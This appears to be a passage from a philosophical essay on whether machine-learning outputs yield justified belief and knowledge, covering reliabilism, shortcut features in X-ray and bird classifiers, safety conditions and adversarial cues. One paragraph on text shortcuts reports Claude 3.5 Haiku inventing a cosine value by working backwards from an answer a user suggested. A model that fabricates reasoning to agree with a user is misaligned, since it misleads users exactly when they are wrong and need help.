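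In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons instead takes his categories from science, describing a process by its algorithm and the general factors that affect how it runs. Different algorithms can give the same results, as when one calculator multiplies by looking up answers in a table and another by repeated addition. To avoid splitting algorithms endlessly, for example by treating the recognition of dogs and of cats as separate processes, Lyons asks whether damage could separate them. If no injury could stop someone from recognising dogs without also stopping her from recognising cats, she uses one process for both.

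This test is easier to carry out on a network than on a brain. Researchers could disable different parts of version C and see whether doing so ever stops its answers about politicians without affecting those about writers. If it never does, all the names probably go through the same process. On Lyons's view, an answer about a politician is then as well justified as the overall figure of 85% allows, unless there is a defeater. Which general factors should count is less clear for a network, since Lyons identifies them by psychological laws.

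In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, Olsson (2016) uses psychological findings about how people categorize objects to predict how they will describe ways of forming beliefs. People shown a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, not a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair, because the middle category is both simple and informative. Similarly, Olsson expects people who see Wilma looking at a tree in daylight to say that she is seeing a tree and to judge this reliable. Alvin Goldman objected that adding details can keep reversing the verdict. For example, seeing someone is reliable, seeing someone who is partly hidden is not, and seeing someone whose face is visible but whose body is partly hidden is reliable again.

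Lyons points out that theories like Olsson's explain how people judge whether a belief is justified, and that those judgments may be wrong. For example, most people would say that the bird classifier recognises birds, but that description hides its dependence on water.

### Shortcuts in X-rays and text

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, bases his main example on a 2021 study of such networks by DeGrave and colleagues. The X-rays of patients without COVID came from the US National Institutes of Health, and those of patients with it came from a collection on GitHub. The two collections also differed in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. A network could therefore do well in training partly by telling the collections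 apart.

Researchers can look for such shortcuts with programs that estimate which parts of a picture most affected the output. In the X-ray example, these programs highlighted areas outside the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues used these results to make pictures that combined healthy lungs with background features from COVID patients, and performance was worse on them. Researchers can test a bird classifier in the same way by taking a picture of a gull over water that the model identifies correctly and replacing the gull with a warbler, a land bird, while keeping the background. If the output is still "gull", the model was relying on the water.

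The changed pictures are needed because a feature can affect a model's internal states without making its outputs any less reliable. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and outputs 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, depending on y. When x is 0, z is 0. So y changes the internal state, but the output is always right. A researcher who found y in the model's activations might wrongly conclude that it was using a harmful shortcut.

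Shortcuts also occur in text. Classifiers that judge whether a film review is favourable can rely on the film's genre. A language model can use a user's suggestion as a shortcut, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it invented a value for a cosine by working backwards from the answer a user had suggested. Following the user may often give the right answer, but it fails when the user is wrong, which is when the user most needs help. Probes can also fail when the task changes. In 2025, probes that predicted right answers to factual questions did no better than chance on mathematical word problems.

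The familiarity state in version C is a shortcut that training created by rewarding answers that sounded sure. If the share of politicians among the familiar names rises from 10% to 60% during an election, the success rate falls from 85% to 60% (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40%), although nothing inside the model has changed. Developers who monitored only average accuracy would notice the drop after users had received many wrong answers. Testing each subject separately before release would have revealed the problem.

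### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

The X-ray network might turn out to be reliable in practice because patients with COVID usually happen to be positioned as they were in training. Vandenburgh accepts that its users may then have justified beliefs, but argues that they don't know its diagnoses are correct. He compares them to someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. Her belief about the time is justified, but true only by luck.

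High accuracy can also come from statistics that have little to do with the particular case. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, it probably owned the bus that caused a crash, but a court shouldn't hold it liable for that reason alone. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always reports no disease is right 98% of the time, even though nothing about a patient affects its output.

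Vandenburgh thinks that what is missing in such cases is safety, a condition that many philosophers place on knowledge. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been false. Philosophers explain this by comparing the actual world, w, with other ways things could have been. If d(w, w′) measures how different another possible world w′ is, then a belief that p is safe if and only if

p is true in every w′ where d(w, w′) < ε and the person still believes p

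where ε sets the limit of what counts as nearby. The belief about the time is unsafe, because the clock would still have shown 8:14 a minute later. A correct diagnosis is unsafe if the network would have given it to a healthy patient in the same position.

Safety is a kind of local reliability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from the reliability of a process over a wide range of cases. A change in local conditions can therefore take away knowledge even if the model stays the same. Suppose a network mistakes SARS, another lung disease, for COVID. In a hospital with 100 COVID patients and one SARS patient, about 1% of its positive diagnoses are wrong. With 50 SARS patients instead of one, a third are wrong. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if it is likely enough given the output. If the threshold for "likely enough" is 5%, a correct diagnosis is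 safe in the first hospital but not in the second.

For the same reason, he denies that Henry knows he is looking at a real barn in the original story, where Henry has no idea that there are fakes. Henry's belief may still be justified, because a justified belief can fall short of knowledge.

Safety may not capture whether a classifier relies on the right features. If warblers never went near water, a classifier could safely identify a gull from the water alone. Vandenburgh acknowledges that animals and their backgrounds aren't independent, and that deciding which combinations to test is hard. Researchers also can't judge how different two possible worlds are just by comparing pictures pixel by pixel. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the world. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a COVID patient's, the two pictures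 would be identical, but the world in which this happened would be very different.

The generality problem also arises here. Wallbridge notes that only beliefs formed in the same way count for safety, so we still have to specify what counts as the same way. We must also consider other beliefs the method could have produced. Otherwise, a lucky guess about a digit of pi would count as safe, because the digit couldn't have been different.

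For version B, whether the link's accidental origin matters for knowledge depends partly on how we describe the user's method. If her method is to believe a model with exactly these weights, her beliefs are as safe as those of someone using version A. But if her method is to believe whatever this machine outputs, it could easily have given her many false beliefs, since the disk fault could just as well have connected answering to commas.

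### What a stop-sign detector detects

Cappelen and Dever ask what makes a program a stop-sign detector. Suppose every stop sign in the training photographs was a red octagon and nothing else was. A state that occurs for red octagons would then occur for the same pictures as one that occurs for stop signs. If the program later meets a red octagonal advertisement and outputs "stop sign", the output is false. The internal state may also have been mistaken, or it may have correctly registered a red octagon, with the mistake arising in the step from that state to the output.

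The history of training doesn't settle whether the state's function is to indicate stop signs or red octagons. On Dretske's account, a state acquires the function of indicating something when training gives it control over the output because it indicates that thing. Training gave this state control both because it indicated red octagons and because it indicated stop signs. The developers labelled the pictures by whether they showed stop signs, which could be a reason to count only the second explanation, but the training steps would have been the same if they had wanted a detector of red octagons.

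The familiarity state raises the same question. When version C gives a wrong answer about a politician, the state is correct if it means only that the name is familiar, but mistaken if it means that the answer will be right. We can't decide between these descriptions from tests under changed conditions alone, but the tests show where the difference matters. When the questions are about politicians, familiarity still indicates a common name but no longer indicates a right answer.

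### Predictive features that people cannot see

We can dismiss the space above a patient's shoulders as a shortcut because we know that it has nothing to do with the disease. Other cues are harder to judge. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied pictures altered so slightly that people couldn't see the change. A network could output "dog" for a picture that still looked exactly like a horse. They found that these alterations can contain patterns that help networks classify ordinary pictures correctly, so such a network isn't necessarily responding to meaningless noise.

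Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation. They labeled each altered picture with the network's wrong output, so that a picture of a horse might be labeled "dog", and trained a new network on these pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did far better than chance on unaltered pictures. It had apparently learned from patterns that people can't see but that do tend to appear in photographs of dogs.

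A strange cue therefore need not be an arbitrary trigger. A bloodhound can follow a scent that no person can smell, and the scent is still a good guide to where someone went. The network's cue is more fragile, since a tiny change to a picture can remove it or add it where it doesn't belong, but that doesn't make it irrelevant. A cue can also be the wrong one to rely on even though it is easy to see and hard to remove, as with the water behind a bird.

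Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this research among their examples of networks using concepts that aren't obvious to people. But they conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to succeed on new cases. They point out that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it without ever learning to generalise, so success on new cases suggests that a network has found some regularity. If they are right, a cue may seem strange only because nobody has explained it yet. But a regularity can still be a shortcut. The space above the shoulders was a real regularity in the X-ray collections, and it would have helped with new pictures from the same collections.

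Vandenburgh argues that users can still know things from a network that such tiny changes can fool, because people are easy to fool too. Visitors to an ordinary zoo know that they are looking at zebras, even though someone could disguise a mule as one. Whether users can rely on the network depends on how likely anyone is to alter the pictures where it is used. For a hospital, it may be enough to keep outsiders away from the X-rays. A social media company can't control who uploads pictures, so its networks may need to resist such changes.

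### When good evidence meets bad conditions

Philosophers have discussed an extreme change of conditions since the 1980s. Most people judge that Renée, the victim of the deceiving demon, is still justified in her beliefs about her surroundings, although the demon makes nearly all of them false. This is the new evil demon problem for reliabilism, which seems to imply that she isn't. (The old demon was Descartes's, and his question was whether we can know that we aren't victims ourselves.)

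In *Experience Does Justify Belief*, Silins argues that the problem is worse. If a demon makes its victim's experiences reliably misleading, her seeming to see a tree reliably indicates that there is no tree. A theory that equates evidence with reliable indication implies that she is justified in believing that there isn't one. She could even collect many beliefs of the form "there is no tree, but I seem to see one", and conclude that her experiences are misleading. It is hard to accept that she could discover the demon's trick so easily.

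A reliabilist might reply that an experience can justify only what it represents, so an experience of a tree can't justify denying that there is a tree. Silins answers that an experience of smoke can justify believing that there is a fire, even though it doesn't represent one. A reliabilist might also reply that the victim has plenty of apparent testimony that there are trees around her, which might defeat her justification for denying that there is a tree. But that testimony is unreliable too, so a reliabilist has little reason to think it does.

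The pictures with swapped backgrounds have the same structure as the victim's case. Water indicates a landbird in these pictures, but it would be odd to say that the classifier has evidence for "landbird" when it can only respond to water by outputting "waterbird". A process reliabilist can avoid this result, because nothing in the classifier leads from water to "landbird", just as nothing in the victim leads from seeming to see a tree to denying that there is one. Silins's stronger objection therefore seems to damage theories based on indication more than theories based on processes. But process reliabilists still have to say whether the victim's ordinary beliefs are justified.

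Their answers depend on where a process has to be reliable, and Lyons lists several possibilities. On one view, it must be reliable wherever the person is using it, so the victim isn't justified, and the water cue stops being good evidence when the backgrounds are swapped. Other views look at the corresponding conditions in the actual world, or at "normal worlds", and the victim's beliefs can then be justified because vision works well there. Another view looks at the environment the process was designed for. On that view, if the classifier's designers meant it for ordinary photographs, its use of water would still count as reliable after the swap.

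The last answer works in the victim's favor, but it also lets too many shortcuts pass. Developers could defend almost any shortcut by saying that the model was designed for pictures like those in its training data. The X-ray network would pass if its intended environment contained only pictures from the two collections, but it would fail if that environment was hospitals, which is surely what its developers had in mind.

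Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on the thinker's own mind. They think the victim is as justified as we are, because her mind is just like ours. Silins agrees that the victim's beliefs are justified. He thinks an experience can sometimes justify a belief about the outside world without the thinker needing independent reason to believe anything else. If a model's state can be evidence in a similar way, it should remain evidence when conditions change, as long as the model's other states stay the same.

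But this doesn't make the water cue evidence. The victim has an experience as of a tree and believes there is a tree. Water in a picture isn't an experience as of a waterbird, so an internalist would probably say it supports "waterbird" only for a thinker with reason to believe the two go together. The classifier has no such reason, whichever pictures it receives. On this view, the cue wasn't evidence for the classifier even when 95% of its answers were right, so the change of conditions didn't affect whether it was evidence.

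The familiarity state is harder to classify because it may represent something about whether the model knows the answer, rather than the answer itself. If it does, an internalist could say that it gives the model some reason to answer, even when the questions are about politicians. A reliabilist who looks at the conditions of use would say that it no longer does. They could agree about a model that answered despite having read and understood a warning that familiar names are misleading on this subject. The internalist would count the warning as a new reason in the model's mind, and a reliabilist who allows for defeaters would count it as long as the model had a reliable way of using it.
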